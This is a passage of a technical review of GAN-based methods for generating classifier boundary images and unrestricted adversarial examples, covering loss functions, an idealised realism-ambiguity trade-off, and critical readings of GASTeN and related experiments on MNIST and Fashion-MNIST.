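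Training a separate two-class classifier and GAN for every pair of digits would take 45 classifiers and 45 GANs. These classifiers would also differ from the ten-class network. Teixeira and colleagues made a similar change when they tested AmbiGAN's images on ConvNeXt and ViT, two large pretrained image classifiers. They replaced the last layer of each with a single output and fine-tuned the network on two classes. A network trained only on eights and nines may draw the boundary between them in a different place than a ten-class network does, because it can only divide the probability for a badly drawn eight between those two classes, while a ten-class network can also assign some to three.

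The pairs were chosen by eye. GASTeNv2 uses sevens and ones, and fives and threes, because they look similar. AmbiGAN uses eights and nines, and dresses and T-shirts, because people can easily inspect the results. Counting which classes the classifier mixes up on the test set would be less subjective, but an accurate classifier makes too few errors for that. At 99.1% accuracy, it gets 90 of MNIST's 10,000 test images wrong, and there are 90 ways to mistake one digit for another, so each mistake occurs once on average.

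*SINVAD* (2020) describes a search that gives further evidence of which classes a network confuses. A genetic algorithm starts from an image of one class and looks for an image that the network assigns to a chosen other class. The search often fails, and the number of successes in 1,000 attempts indicates how easily the network confuses that pair. When class labels were gradually mixed, this count tracked the amount of mixing much more closely than test errors, which changed only once the mixing was heavy.

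### One label for the drawing, one target for the score

A conditional GAN can work with a ten-class classifier as it stands, because there are two separate places to specify a class. Write $f_k(x)$ for the score that the target classifier gives class $k$. The generator's loss becomes

$$L_G = -\log D(G(z,a)\mid a) + \alpha\,\ell\big(f(G(z,a)),\,T\big)$$

The label $a$ goes to the generator and the discriminator and determines what the image should show. The target $T$ is a list of ten scores that the frozen classifier should give, and $\ell$ measures how far its actual scores are from that list.

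If $T$ puts all its probability on another class $b$, the generator learns to make unrestricted adversarial examples, such as shirts that the classifier labels as coats. If $T$ puts half on $a$ and half on $b$, the generator learns to make boundary images.

Success is harder to verify for the shirts labelled as coats than for boundary images. The image must still be a shirt, but it has no true label, only the one given to the generator. If the generator draws a coat instead, the classifier will also label it "coat", correctly. For a boundary image, some drift from $a$ towards $b$ is acceptable and may even be what the researcher wants.

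### Getting the wrong label without drawing the wrong class

The simplest loss for this purpose is the classifier's own training loss, with the wrong label in place of the right one. *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net* (Yu, Song and Lu, 2019) uses this loss in both of its methods, CGAN-F and CGAN-Adv. With the usual cross-entropy, the loss for an image $x$ of class $a$ and a wrong label $b$ is $-\log f_b(x)$, where $f_b(x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to $b$. The loss approaches zero as that probability approaches one.

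This loss keeps pushing after the label has changed. It is still 0.69 at a score of 0.5, and falls to 0.01 only at a score of 0.99. Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, shows the result on MNIST. Ones and sevens with "two" as their target grew spots at the top and bottom, which made them look more like twos. Tsai's remedy is to mask the loss for images that already have the wanted label:

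$$L_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I\big[\hat{y}(x_i)\neq b\big]\; J\big(f(x_i),\,b\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}(x_i)$ is the label the classifier gives image $x_i$, $J$ is the classification loss, and $I$ is 1 when the label is not $b$ and 0 when it is. Once an image has crossed the decision boundary, only the GAN loss acts on it. If that loss moves the image back across, the attack loss returns. The images should therefore collect just past the boundary, although Tsai was not trying to make boundary images.

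Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, work with the classifier's raw outputs instead of its scores. If $h_k$ is the raw output for class $k$, their loss for a chosen target is

$$l_{\text{targeted}} = \max_{k\neq b} h_k(x) - h_b(x)$$

The difference $\max_{k\neq b} h_k(x) - h_b(x)$, where $h_k(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $k$, is positive while some other class scores higher than $b$, zero on the decision boundary, and negative once the classifier chooses $b$. A second version, $h_a(x) - \max_{k\neq a} h_k(x)$, accepts any label other than $a$, so training determines which class becomes $b$.

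Dunn and colleagues also measured how far this loss conflicts with the GAN loss. At each training step they computed the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. Starting from random weights, it moved towards −1. Starting from a pretrained generator, the conflict was much weaker, so they add the classifier term late, as GASTeN does. They then multiply the two losses instead of adding them:

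$$l_{\text{finetune}} = s(l_{\text{GAN}})\cdot s(l_{\text{targeted}}), \qquad s(l) = \begin{cases} 1+e^{l} & l \le 0 \\ 2+l & l > 0 \end{cases}$$

The slope of $s$ is 1 while $l$ is positive and $e^{l}$ after that. If the target class trails by 3, the slope is 1, and if it leads by 3, the slope is only 0.05. This works like a gradual form of Tsai's mask, and it applies to the GAN loss as well, so an image that is already good enough in one respect gets less pressure to improve further in it. (The full formula subtracts a margin $\kappa$ from $l_{\text{targeted}}$. Its printed sign is the reverse of what the accompanying description requires, but this has no effect on the experiments, which all set $\kappa = 0$.)

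The share of misclassified images rose to nearly 100%, but the images became visibly unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues therefore use the combined loss only at randomly chosen training steps, with a probability they call the attack rate. They set this rate to 0.1 for MNIST, so about nine steps in ten train the generator on the ordinary GAN loss alone.

CGAN-F also starts from a pretrained conditional GAN, but it changes the discriminator's labels. The discriminator receives real shirts with the label "shirt" and generated shirts with their target label, "coat", and learns to reject the generated ones. Every $n$ iterations, the generated shirts get the label "shirt" instead, which Yu and colleagues say makes the images more likely to remain recognisable.

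Relabelling probably makes most updates teach the discriminator to check that image and label agree, and rather little about image quality, because a shirt labelled "coat" is a mismatch however well it is drawn. The paper describes the relabelling as a way of helping the generator, but whether it helps depends on which label accompanies the image when the generator is updated, and the printed algorithm omits that label. The discriminator favours images that look like shirts if the label is "shirt", but images that look like coats if it is "coat", which would defeat the purpose.

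CGAN-Adv generates the image and the deception separately. One part of the generator outputs an image $x'$ and another a perturbation $r$, and the finished image is

$$x_f = \frac{x' + p\,r}{1+p}$$

With $p = 0.25$, this is 80% image and 20% perturbation, and the division keeps pixel values within the permitted range. The loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{CGAN}} + \alpha L_{\text{fool}} + \beta L_m + \gamma L_{\text{recg}}$$

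$L_{\text{fool}}$ is the classification loss with the wrong label, $L_m$ keeps the perturbation small, and $L_{\text{recg}}$ is low when the discriminator classifies the finished image as a real image of class $a$. The weights are $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 50$ and $\gamma = 0.4$.

$L_m$ is supposed to keep the perturbation from shrinking below an average size $c$, because training becomes unstable if it does. The printed formula is the mean of $\lvert r\rvert - c$, so the constant $c$ has no effect on training, and a second absolute value or a cutoff is presumably missing. In the finished system, the perturbation averaged about 13.2% of the size of the raw image, and details such as shirt patterns and the holes in sandals survived.

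The methods also differ in how many generators they need. In CGAN-F, the generator takes 62 random numbers and a ten-number label for the class to draw. Because the target is not an input, each generator learns one fixed map from drawn classes to targets, so covering all 90 ordered pairs would take at least nine generators. Dunn and colleagues train one generator for each target class, plus one for the version that accepts any error. Tsai gives the generator both labels, $a$ and $b$, so a single generator can handle every pair.

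### How often it works, and who checks

Yu and colleagues drew up two maps at random and used both for digits and clothing:

| Class drawn | Target in map 1 | Target in map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, T-shirt | 7, sneaker | 6, shirt |
| 1, trouser | 3, dress | 7, sneaker |
| 2, pullover | 9, ankle boot | 1, trouser |
| 3, dress | 1, trouser | 5, sandal |
| 4, coat | 2, pullover | 0, T-shirt |
| 5, sandal | 8, bag | 8, bag |
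| 6, shirt | 5, sandal | 4, coat |
| 7, sneaker | 0, T-shirt | 9, ankle boot |
| 8, bag | 4, coat | 2, pullover |
| 9, ankle boot | 6, shirt | 3, dress |

The target classifiers were 99.1% accurate on MNIST and 92.0% on Fashion-MNIST. CGAN-F did well on pairs with similar outlines, such as pullover and coat, and poorly on pairs such as trouser and sneaker. I would not give the successes much weight, because it is hardest to tell with similar pairs whether the image still shows the class the generator was conditioned on. At 28 by 28 pixels, an image generated as a coat and classified as a pullover may really show a pullover.

 

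The classifier mislabelled every CGAN-Adv example that Yu and colleagues show, and they judge that people can easily recognise most of them. They call the success rate high but give no figure, and nobody else checked the labels. They report that CGAN-Adv took 13 milliseconds per image over 10,000 images, compared with 53 to 80 for four methods that perturb existing images. The 13 milliseconds excludes the time spent training the generator.

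Tsai reports success rates against classifiers that were trained to resist adversarial examples and published as a public challenge. On MNIST, the generator's attacks succeeded 64.20% of the time, compared with 10.38% for the best listed attack that perturbs real digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the rates were 61.90% and 52.94%. For CIFAR-10, Tsai started from a pretrained generator, which needs only a few epochs of retraining.

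Tsai concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair. The MNIST challenge lets attackers change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a generator that creates images from scratch has no such limit. The limit also makes it likely that a perturbed seven is still a seven. A generator that ignored label $a$ and drew perfect examples of $b$ would have a success rate near 100%. Tsai offers a grid of 100 sample digits for readers to inspect as evidence that his generator does not do this, and he admits that some of the CIFAR-10 images are unconvincing.

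Dunn and colleagues mainly attacked an MNIST classifier that is mathematically guaranteed to keep the same label for 94.2% of test digits when each pixel changes by up to 0.1. The guarantee does not cover digits generated from scratch. For each pair of drawn class and target label, they generated images until the classifier had given 200 of them the target label or 100 seconds had passed. Only one pair, zeros labelled as ones, produced no such images. The researchers then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label the images, collecting 100 judgements for each pair, and mixed in some images with known labels to catch careless work.

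When any wrong label counted as a success, the workers gave 80% of the images the intended label on average. Success was doubtful for the other 20% because people did not see the class the generator was supposed to draw. The match rate was 90% against an ordinary classifier. The guaranteed classifier probably forces larger changes to the digit, which are more likely to alter what people see.

The same check on a GAN without the finetuning gave 66%, or 58% with a chosen target, and far fewer of its images fooled the classifier. So about a third of the apparent classifier errors from an ordinary conditional GAN may be generator errors. Tsai's 64.20% is not corrected for this, so it is best read as an upper limit on the share of real successes.

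A digit can be recognisable without looking real. Dunn and colleagues also showed workers one generated digit among nine real ones and asked them to pick out the generated one. The workers missed about 50% of the generated digits, or 60% of those aimed at the ordinary classifier. If the generated digits were indistinguishable from real ones, workers would miss 90% of them.

Dunn and colleagues also applied the method to ImageNet by finetuning BigGAN, a large pretrained generator of photographs. Within 40 steps, the classifier mislabelled over 99% of its images. Getting the classifier to assign a chosen label was harder, and it typically took about 100 steps before more than 10% of images received that label. Image quality also fell. The Inception Score, an older measure of realism and variety (higher is better), typically dropped from 70 to about 12. People checked the labels only for digits,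 so the 99% may include many photographs that no longer show the intended class.

### Why a uniform target fails with ten classes

For boundary images, an obvious idea is to carry over the uniform target from the two-class case, where equal scores mean 0.5 each. With ten classes, equal scores mean 0.1 each, which is a different request. Suppose that an image lies exactly on the boundary between four and nine, with 0.48 for each and 0.005 for each of the other eight digits. Its divergence from the uniform distribution is

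$$\text{KL}(U\,\|\,f) = 0.2\,\log\frac{0.1}{0.48} + 0.8\,\log\frac{0.1}{0.005} \approx 2.08$$

A clear four, with probability 0.955 for four and 0.005 for each other digit, has a divergence of 2.47. The ideal boundary image therefore lowers the loss by less than a sixth of the possible amount, and the generator can lower it much further by making the image look a little like all ten digits.

Few realistic images look equally like all ten digits to a classifier. *Bayes-TrEx* (2020), which describes a method for sampling images that produce chosen classifier scores, includes images that are ambiguous between each pair of digits and others that are equally ambiguous across all ten. The ten-way images are all very blurry and not very realistic. Part of the blur may come from the image model, a variational autoencoder, which generally makes blurrier images than a GAN.

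*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) takes a related approach with a diffusion model, maximising the entropy of a classifier's scores on digits. Entropy is also highest when all ten scores are equal, though it rewards a tie between two classes more, giving it $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ out of a possible $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. The paper calls this untargeted guidance, which is a fair description because the objective doesn't select a pair. It suits a researcher who wants to find confusion between any classes. The boundary conditional GAN mentioned earlier is partly targeted, because its label fixes the class to draw but its uniform penalty leaves the second class open.

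Requiring only that the classifier give equal scores to the two chosen classes isn't enough. An image that scores 0.05 for four, 0.05 for nine and 0.9 for seven would meet this requirement, even though the classifier would label it a seven.

### Half for each of two classes

Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, in *Interpretable Generative Stress Testing*, a conference poster, use a target that names the pair. It is $B = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0, \ldots)$, with a half for each chosen class and zero for the rest, and the loss is its divergence from the classifier's scores:

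$$\text{KL}(B\,\|\,f(x)) = \sum_k B_k \log\frac{B_k}{f_k(x)} = \tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{f_a(x)} + \tfrac12\log\frac{1/2}{f_b(x)}$$

The classes with zero in $B$ drop out of the sum, but all scores add up to 1, so any score the classifier gives those classes reduces $f_a + f_b$.

The poster's example is a classifier of dog breeds, with golden retriever and labrador retriever as the pair. One image scores 0.48 and 0.42 for these, with the remaining 0.10 split between cocker spaniel and border collie. Its divergence is

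$$\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.48} + \tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.42} = 0.020 + 0.087 \approx 0.11$$

Another scores 0.10 and 0.88, so the classifier is fairly sure that it shows a labrador. Its divergence is

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.10} + \tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{0.88} = 0.805 - 0.283 \approx 0.52$$

Two different faults contribute to these numbers, and they can be separated. Let $m = f_a + f_b$ be the total score of the pair and $q = f_a/m$ the first class's share of it. Then

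$$\text{KL}(B\,\|\,f) = -\log m \;-\; \tfrac12\log\big(4q(1-q)\big)$$

The first term grows as the classifier gives more of its score to other classes, and the second grows as its scores for the pair become less equal. With only two classes, $m = 1$ and the formula reduces to the divergence from the uniform distribution. The table includes the two images from the poster and a third, invented one.

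| Scores for the pair | Leakage, $-\log m$ | Imbalance | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 and 0.42 | 0.105 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 and 0.88 | 0.020 | 0.502 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.51 |

Almost all of the first image's divergence of 0.11 comes from leakage to other breeds, and hardly any from the gap between 0.48 and 0.42. The second and third images have nearly the same divergence for opposite reasons. The third gives the two retrievers equal probability, but if its remaining 0.40 all goes to border collie, the classifier labels the image border collie, and the image isn't on the boundary between the two retrievers. It is therefore better to report $m$ and $q$ alongside the divergence.

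As in the two-class case, the signal to the generator does not fade when the classifier is very confident. The slope of the loss with respect to the raw output for class $k$ is $f_k - B_k$. For the confident labrador, the slope is $-0.40$ for golden retriever and $0.38$ for labrador, so gradient descent raises the golden retriever output and lowers the labrador output. For the first image, the largest slopes are $-0.08$ for labrador and $0.08$ for border collie, so the main correction moves score from border collie to labrador. The loss has to be $\text{KL}(B\,\|\,f)$ because $\text{KL}(f\,\|\,B)$ is infinite whenever any class outside the pair has a score above zero, and softmax scores are always above zero.

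Gomes and colleagues apply this target to an image diffusion model, but it needs only a classifier with accessible gradients, so it would also work in the loss of a conditional GAN. The difficulty there is choosing the label input. If the label is "four", the discriminator favours legible fours, so the generator has to produce fours that are ambiguous only to this classifier. A label that is half "four" and half "nine" lets the discriminator reject the image from the label alone, because every real image has a single label.

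### Conditioning on the whole score vector

CP-GAN removes this difficulty by giving real images mixed labels too. *Class-Distinct and Class-Mutual Image Generation with GANs* (Kaneko, Ushiku and Harada, 2018) introduced it for data whose classes overlap. For example, if class A holds the digits below five and class B the even digits, then 0, 2 and 4 belong to both. An AC-GAN favours easily recognised images, so it tends to generate distinct images for each class even when the classes overlap.

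Kaneko and colleagues change the generator's input and its loss. They pass a real image $x^r$ through the classifier and give the generator the whole list of scores, $s^r$, in place of a single label. The generator makes an image $G(z, s^r)$, the classifier scores it in turn, and the loss compares the two lists:

$$L_{\text{KL-CP}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(s^r\,\|\,s^g)\big], \qquad s^g = C\big(G(z, s^r)\big)$$

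If the real image scored 0.5 for class A and 0.5 for class B, the generated image should too. The discriminator is trained only to distinguish real images from generated ones and receives no label, so it cannot use an unusual label to detect a fake. After training, a user can enter the class scores by hand, such as 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. A small second GAN can also generate realistic scores, so a real image is not needed each time, with almost no loss of quality.

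To test CP-GAN, Kaneko and colleagues regrouped the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five overlapping ones. Airplanes belong only to class A, while automobiles belong to both A and B, and the networks never receive the original class names. A request for half A and half B should therefore produce an automobile. Averaged over pure and mixed requests, CP-GAN produced the expected kind of object in 95.0% of cases, against 36.6% for an AC-GAN and 50.9% for the best alternative. Its FID was also slightly better than the AC-GAN's (12.5 against 13.7). With a different GAN architecture, its accuracy fell to 64.9%, still ahead of the others, so the result depends a good deal on the architecture.

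Raising the weight on the new loss from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy from 77.4% to 95.0% and worsened FID by only 0.3 points. Raising it further to 1 added less than two percentage points of accuracy and brought FID to 13.9.

The automobiles in this experiment are ordinary, clear automobiles, not shapes halfway between two classes. Their half-and-half score is correct because their training labels are divided between A and B. CP-GAN learns to draw what two classes share if the data contain images that fit both, but few images fit both fours and nines.

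CP-GAN also trains its classifier together with the GAN instead of freezing it beforehand, and the classifier shares layers with the discriminator. Kaneko and colleagues found that the classifier must not learn its labels too well. Without dropout, a technique that limits memorisation by switching off random parts of the network during training, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 51.7%. A classifier that has memorised its labels gives nearly every real image class scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves the generator with few lists of mixed scores to learn from.

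An accurate, frozen digit classifier would cause the same shortage. A researcher could compensate by giving the generator $B = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0, \ldots)$ during training and using $\text{KL}(B\,\|\,f)$ as the loss for the resulting images. The generator could then cover all 45 pairs of classes with one set of weights, though it would have no real examples to imitate for most pairs. It could not make shirts that the classifier labels as coats, because $B$ specifies both what to draw and the scores the classifier should give.

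## The trade-off between realism and ambiguity

The realism and ambiguity terms in the generator's loss conflict even when every boundary image is flawless, because ambiguous images are rare in real data. An idealised version of the loss shows how strong this conflict should be, which gives a baseline for the published measurements.

### What an ideal generator would do

Suppose that the GAN loss were exactly the KL divergence between the distribution of generated images, $p_g$, and that of real ones, $p_{\text{data}}$. Write $cd(x) = \lvert C(x) - 0.5\rvert$ for the confusion distance of image $x$. The generator would then minimise

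$$J = \text{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[cd(x)]$$

Both terms are averages over generated images, so they combine into one:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\left[\log\frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{-\alpha\,cd(x)}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[e^{-\alpha\,cd(x)}]$, gives a proper distribution $p^*$, and the objective becomes

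$$J = \text{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p^*) - \log Z, \qquad p^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)\,e^{-\alpha\,cd(x)}}{Z}$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on the generator, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are equal, the best generator is $p_g = p^*$. It generates each image with probability proportional to the image's probability under the real data, times a factor that shrinks exponentially with the distance between the classifier's score and 0.5.

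Take a collection in which 1% of the images are ambiguous, with a confusion distance of 0, and 99% are clear, with a distance of 0.5. The ambiguous share of the best generator's output is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\,e^{-\alpha/2}}$$

| $\alpha$ | Ambiguous share | ACD | $\text{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.495 | 0 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.445 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.200 | 2.09 |
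| 25 | 99.96% | 0.0002 | 4.60 |

The change is abrupt, with most of it between $\alpha = 5$ and $\alpha = 15$, and the two groups are equally common at $\alpha = 2\log 99 \approx 9.2$. The last column shows how much realism is lost, and no generator with the same ACD can lose less.

In this model, the generator draws ambiguous digits exactly as they occur in the real data, so the entire loss of realism comes from drawing too many of them. FID would still rise, because it compares the generated set with all the real images, most of which are clear. A rise in FID therefore doesn't prove that the boundary images look less real. Real images with the same scores would be a fairer reference, but MNIST has only 11,552 training images of threes and fives, and 1% of those is about 116, far too few for FID.

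The loss of realism also depends on how rare the ambiguous images are. If they make up a fraction $p$ of the real data, a generator that makes only ambiguous images has a divergence of $\log(1/p)$, which is 4.6 when $p$ is 1% and 6.9 when it is 0.1%. A more accurate and confident classifier usually leaves fewer real images near its boundary, so images generated to stress-test it should be less realistic.

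### How real GAN training differs

GASTeN uses the non-saturating loss, which is not a KL divergence, so the balance is slightly different. For a fixed discriminator, the generator's loss on an image is $-\log D(x) + \alpha\,cd(x)$. At balance, all the images it makes must have the same loss, or it could do better by making more of those with lower loss. With the best possible discriminator, $-\log D(x)$ equals $\log(1 + p_g(x)/p_{\text{data}}(x))$. If the generator makes only ambiguous digits, it makes them 100 times as often as they occur in the data, and each has a loss of about $\log 101 \approx 4.6$. A clear digit has a loss of at least $\alpha/2$, so once $\alpha$ exceeds 9.2, the generator can't lower its loss by making clear digits.

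Above that value, the actual loss should eliminate clear digits. At $\alpha = 5$, the ambiguous share would be 21%, compared with 11% in the KL version. Under both versions, almost every image should be a boundary image when $\alpha$ is between 20 and 30, the range typically used in experiments with GASTeN.

Gradient descent may not get that far. The derivation assumes that the generator can shift probability freely from clear digits to ambiguous ones, but in training it has to deform one into the other through small changes to its weights. The sigmoid is also nearly flat at its ends, so the gradient that would start this change is small.

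The discriminator also falls short of the ideal. An image that never occurs in the real data carries an infinite KL penalty, so the ideal generator never makes one. In practice, the discriminator is trained only on real images and what the generator has produced so far. It may penalize a legible digit with faint noise only slightly, and if the noise brings the classifier's score to 0.5, the benefit to the generator outweighs the penalty. Gomes and colleagues note that many images near decision boundaries consist of noise with patterns that people cannot see, much like adversarial examples.

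Weak gradients raise ACD by leaving too many clear digits, while a lenient discriminator lowers it by letting the generator reach the boundary too easily, with images that don't resemble the dataset.

### Results with the original method

The original *GASTeN* experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST produced realistic images that were closer to the classifier's decision boundary than the real ones. Cunha and colleagues found some of them confusing even to people, but had trouble finding settings that gave both a low ACD and a low FID. According to Teixeira and colleagues, Cunha's group concluded that it may not always be feasible to deceive a classifier consistently with realistic images.

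In de Jong's runs of the original settings on eights and zeros, FID fell from 17.74 at the end of ordinary training to 12.71 at the end of the second stage. So realism improved during the stage that was expected to reduce it. The GAN had not finished learning to draw digits when the classifier term was added, and the gain from extra training outweighed any loss of realism caused by that term.

The classifier term had achieved little by then. ACD was 0.42, which in the two-group example corresponds to 16% boundary images. (De Jong's abstract attributes the 12.71 and 0.42 to the original work, but they are his own baseline runs.)

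He then gave each of five automatic search methods 80 hours to find better settings for the second stage. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next, found one with an FID of 10.12 and an ACD of 0.34, better than the baseline on both measures. Another setting it found had a lower ACD, 0.29, but its FID was almost 20 points higher, at 29.73.

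De Jong illustrates the trade-off by comparing the second setting with one at 11.99 and 0.43. This comparison is less useful because the setting at 10.12 and 0.34 beats the one at 11.99 and 0.43 on both measures. A trade-off exists only among settings that no other setting beats on both measures (the Pareto front). Away from the front, a better search can improve realism and ambiguity together, as it did here.

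Some of the fall in ACD after the search may come from an easier target classifier, because the search could choose the classifier's number of filters, from one to eight, as well as $\alpha$ and the learning rates. A classifier with fewer filters is usually less accurate, and its boundary is easier to reach.

The Bayesian search results formed two clusters, one with low FID and widely varying ACD, and the other with high FID and lower ACD. De Jong's noisy digits came from settings with an ACD of about 0.25. The discriminator was lenient enough to accept them, so the low-ACD end of his results doesn't represent the trade-off in the ideal model, where every image remains a plausible digit.

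### Two architectures against three classifiers

The GASTeNv2 experiments give the most detailed measurements. Teixeira and colleagues trained small convolutional classifiers with one, two or four filters in the first layer, for one epoch each. Their accuracies were 97.55%, 98.15% and 99.12% on sevens and ones. The classifiers were less accurate on fives and threes, at 91.85%, 94.37% and 96.32%.

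For each classifier, they compared the original GASTeN architecture with an updated one that restores DCGAN's convolutional layers, using the confusion distance as the classifier term in both. They tried $\alpha$ at 20, 25 and 30, with five or ten epochs of pre-training, for a total of 36 runs per pair of digits. They then trained the updated architecture with the Gaussian loss. From each group they took the setting with the lowest ACD, generated 10,000 images, and counted those with a classifier score within 0.1 of the boundary.

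The results for fives and threes were:

| Filters | Architecture and loss | ACD | FID, all images | Images within 0.1 | FID, images within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original, confusion distance | 0.221 | 5.84 | 2,620 | 9.21 |
| 1 | Updated, confusion distance | 0.083 | 20.54 | 6,756 | 20.10 |
| 1 | Updated, Gaussian | 0.081 | 26.61 | 6,613 | 26.14 |
| 2 | Original, confusion distance | 0.290 | 7.82 | 2,021 | – |
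| 2 | Updated, confusion distance | 0.116 | 20.68 | 4,777 | 20.37 |
| 2 | Updated, Gaussian | 0.103 | 28.64 | 5,482 | 28.56 |
| 4 | Original, confusion distance | 0.331 | 11.82 | 1,579 | – |
| 4 | Updated, confusion distance | 0.127 | 24.72 | 4,595 | 24.09 |
| 4 | Updated, Gaussian | 0.110 | 32.77 | 5,074 | 32.18 |

The original architecture has the lower FID throughout, but the updated one produces far more images close to the boundary. Teixeira and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that the original architecture yields the "highest" FID scores. Since lower is better, they must mean the best scores.

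None of the generators comes near the ideal model, which at these values of $\alpha$ would put practically every image on the boundary. The original architecture put 16% to 26% of its images there. For the classifier with one filter, its ACD of 0.221 is little better than the 0.25 that evenly spread scores would give. A larger $\alpha$ did not reliably lower ACD, although it always does in the ideal model. For the same classifier, the original architecture reached its lowest ACD at $\alpha = 20$, the smallest value tried.

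Teixeira and colleagues judge the updated architecture superior because its ACD is lower, its images still look realistic, and its FID stays about the same when only boundary images are counted. But the original architecture's boundary images may be more realistic. For the one classifier that allows a comparison, they have an FID of 9.21, less than half the updated architecture's 20.10. A larger share of ambiguous digits doesn't explain this gap, because both sets contain only boundary images. Sample size doesn't explain it either, since small sets tend to have inflated FIDs and the updated architecture's set is the larger one.

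On this measure, the original architecture makes better boundary images but fewer of them. This is a mild drawback, because extra images are easy to generate. Collecting 6,756 boundary images would require generating about 26,000 digits instead of 10,000 and discarding the rest.

It is unknown whether this also holds for the more accurate classifiers. The dashes in the table mark sets with fewer than 2,048 images, the minimum Teixeira and colleagues needed to compute FID. Inception produces 2,048 features, and the covariance matrix cannot have full rank when there are fewer images than features. Generating about 15,000 images instead of 10,000 would have brought both sets above the minimum.

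An FID difference of ten points is hard to interpret for digits of this kind. Teixeira and colleagues looked at the images with a score of 0.5 and found them realistic and ambiguous for both architectures, with very similar quality.

The figures are also less certain than the published error margins suggest. Teixeira and colleagues average over three runs, and the number of boundary images varies little between them, with standard deviations from 3 to 62. Drawing 10,000 images from one fixed generator would alone give a standard deviation of 37 to 50. The three runs are therefore probably three batches from the same trained generator, and the margins do not include the variation from retraining it.

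### Better classifiers are more expensive to confuse

As the number of filters rises, ACD and FID both get worse for every combination of architecture and loss. The Gaussian loss gives the cleanest comparison because all three generators used $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.005$. From one filter to four, ACD rose from 0.081 to 0.110 and FID from 26.61 to 32.77.

This agrees with the $\log(1/p)$ penalty. The average classification loss on fives and threes was 0.292 for the classifier with one filter and 0.116 for the one with four, which correspond to typical scores of 0.75 and 0.89 for the correct class. The weaker classifier gives ambiguous scores to many real digits, so the generator can produce many realistic images near the decision boundary.

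The weaker gradients of a confident classifier can't easily explain the whole pattern. Weaker gradients alone should keep the generator closer to an ordinary GAN, with a higher ACD and a better FID. But FID got worse too, which suggests that realistic images near the boundary really are scarcer.

Gomes and colleagues also report that FID tends to rise with the number of filters, with a correlation of 0.52 across 15 combinations of classifier and class pair. But they used one, two and four filters for digits and four, eight and sixteen for clothing, so the correlation could arise because clothing is harder to generate.

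### What the Gaussian loss adds

Changing the loss made much less difference than changing the architecture. At the settings with the lowest ACD, the Gaussian loss reduced ACD by a further 0.002 to 0.017 and raised FID by 6 to 8 points. It produced 700 more boundary images per 10,000 for the two-filter classifier and 480 more for the four-filter classifier, but 140 fewer for the one-filter classifier.

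Teixeira and colleagues found that, across all settings, ACD and FID tended to be lower with the Gaussian loss than with the confusion distance loss, and that the Gaussian loss reached the lowest value of each. However, they tried twelve Gaussian settings per classifier and only six for the confusion distance, and the best of twelve will often beat the best of six even if the two losses are equally good. They conclude that the Gaussian loss does not immediately outperform the confusion distance loss, but they prefer the Gaussian loss because its variance can be adjusted.

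### Two collapsed generators

For sevens and ones, the updated architecture again had lower ACD and proportionally higher FID. This pair also produced the only two cases of mode collapse, which the researchers identified by looking at the images. Both used the original architecture with $\alpha = 30$, the largest weight tried.

In the ideal model, a larger $\alpha$ never causes collapse. The factor $e^{-\alpha\,cd(x)}$ gives images with the same score the same weight, so ambiguous digits keep the variety they have in the real data. In real training, only the discriminator penalises repetition, and only after it has learned to recognise the repeated image. A large $\alpha$ can make the loss for one boundary image so low compared with other images that the generator keeps producing it.

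Teixeira and colleagues describe the updated architecture as more reliable because it never collapsed, but the original collapsed only twice, which is weak evidence. With the confusion distance, they trained 36 generators of each architecture across the two pairs of digits. If both architectures were equally prone to collapse, both collapses would occur in the original about a quarter of the time. Including the 72 generators trained with the Gaussian loss, none of which collapsed, lowers this to about 6%, but those runs differ in their loss as well as their architecture.

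### When filtering raised FID by 250 points

Gomes and colleagues got a far worse result when they filtered the images. They trained the original GASTeN with $\alpha = 25$ for three classifiers on each of five class pairs, three of digits and two of clothing. They then kept only the images within 0.1 of the boundary, which on average removed 86% of the 15,000 images from each generator and raised FID by 250 points. They took both figures as signs that GASTeN is inefficient at generating images near the boundary.

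The 86% is consistent with the GASTeNv2 measurements, where the same filter would have removed 74% to 84% of the original architecture's images. The 250 points are not consistent with those experiments, where filtering raised the original architecture's FID by 3.4 points in the one case where it could be computed, and slightly lowered the updated architecture's FID.

Some of the rise must come from FID's upward bias on small sets, which is roughly proportional to $1/n$ for a set of $n$ images. The GASTeNv2 results allow a rough estimate of this bias because Teixeira and colleagues give two FIDs for each of the nine settings in the table, one computed when selecting settings and one computed on the 10,000 images. The second is lower in all nine cases, by 1.8 points on average. If the first used 2,048 images, as the later AmbiGAN evaluation did, and the difference is due to sample size alone,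 the bias is about $4{,}700/n$.

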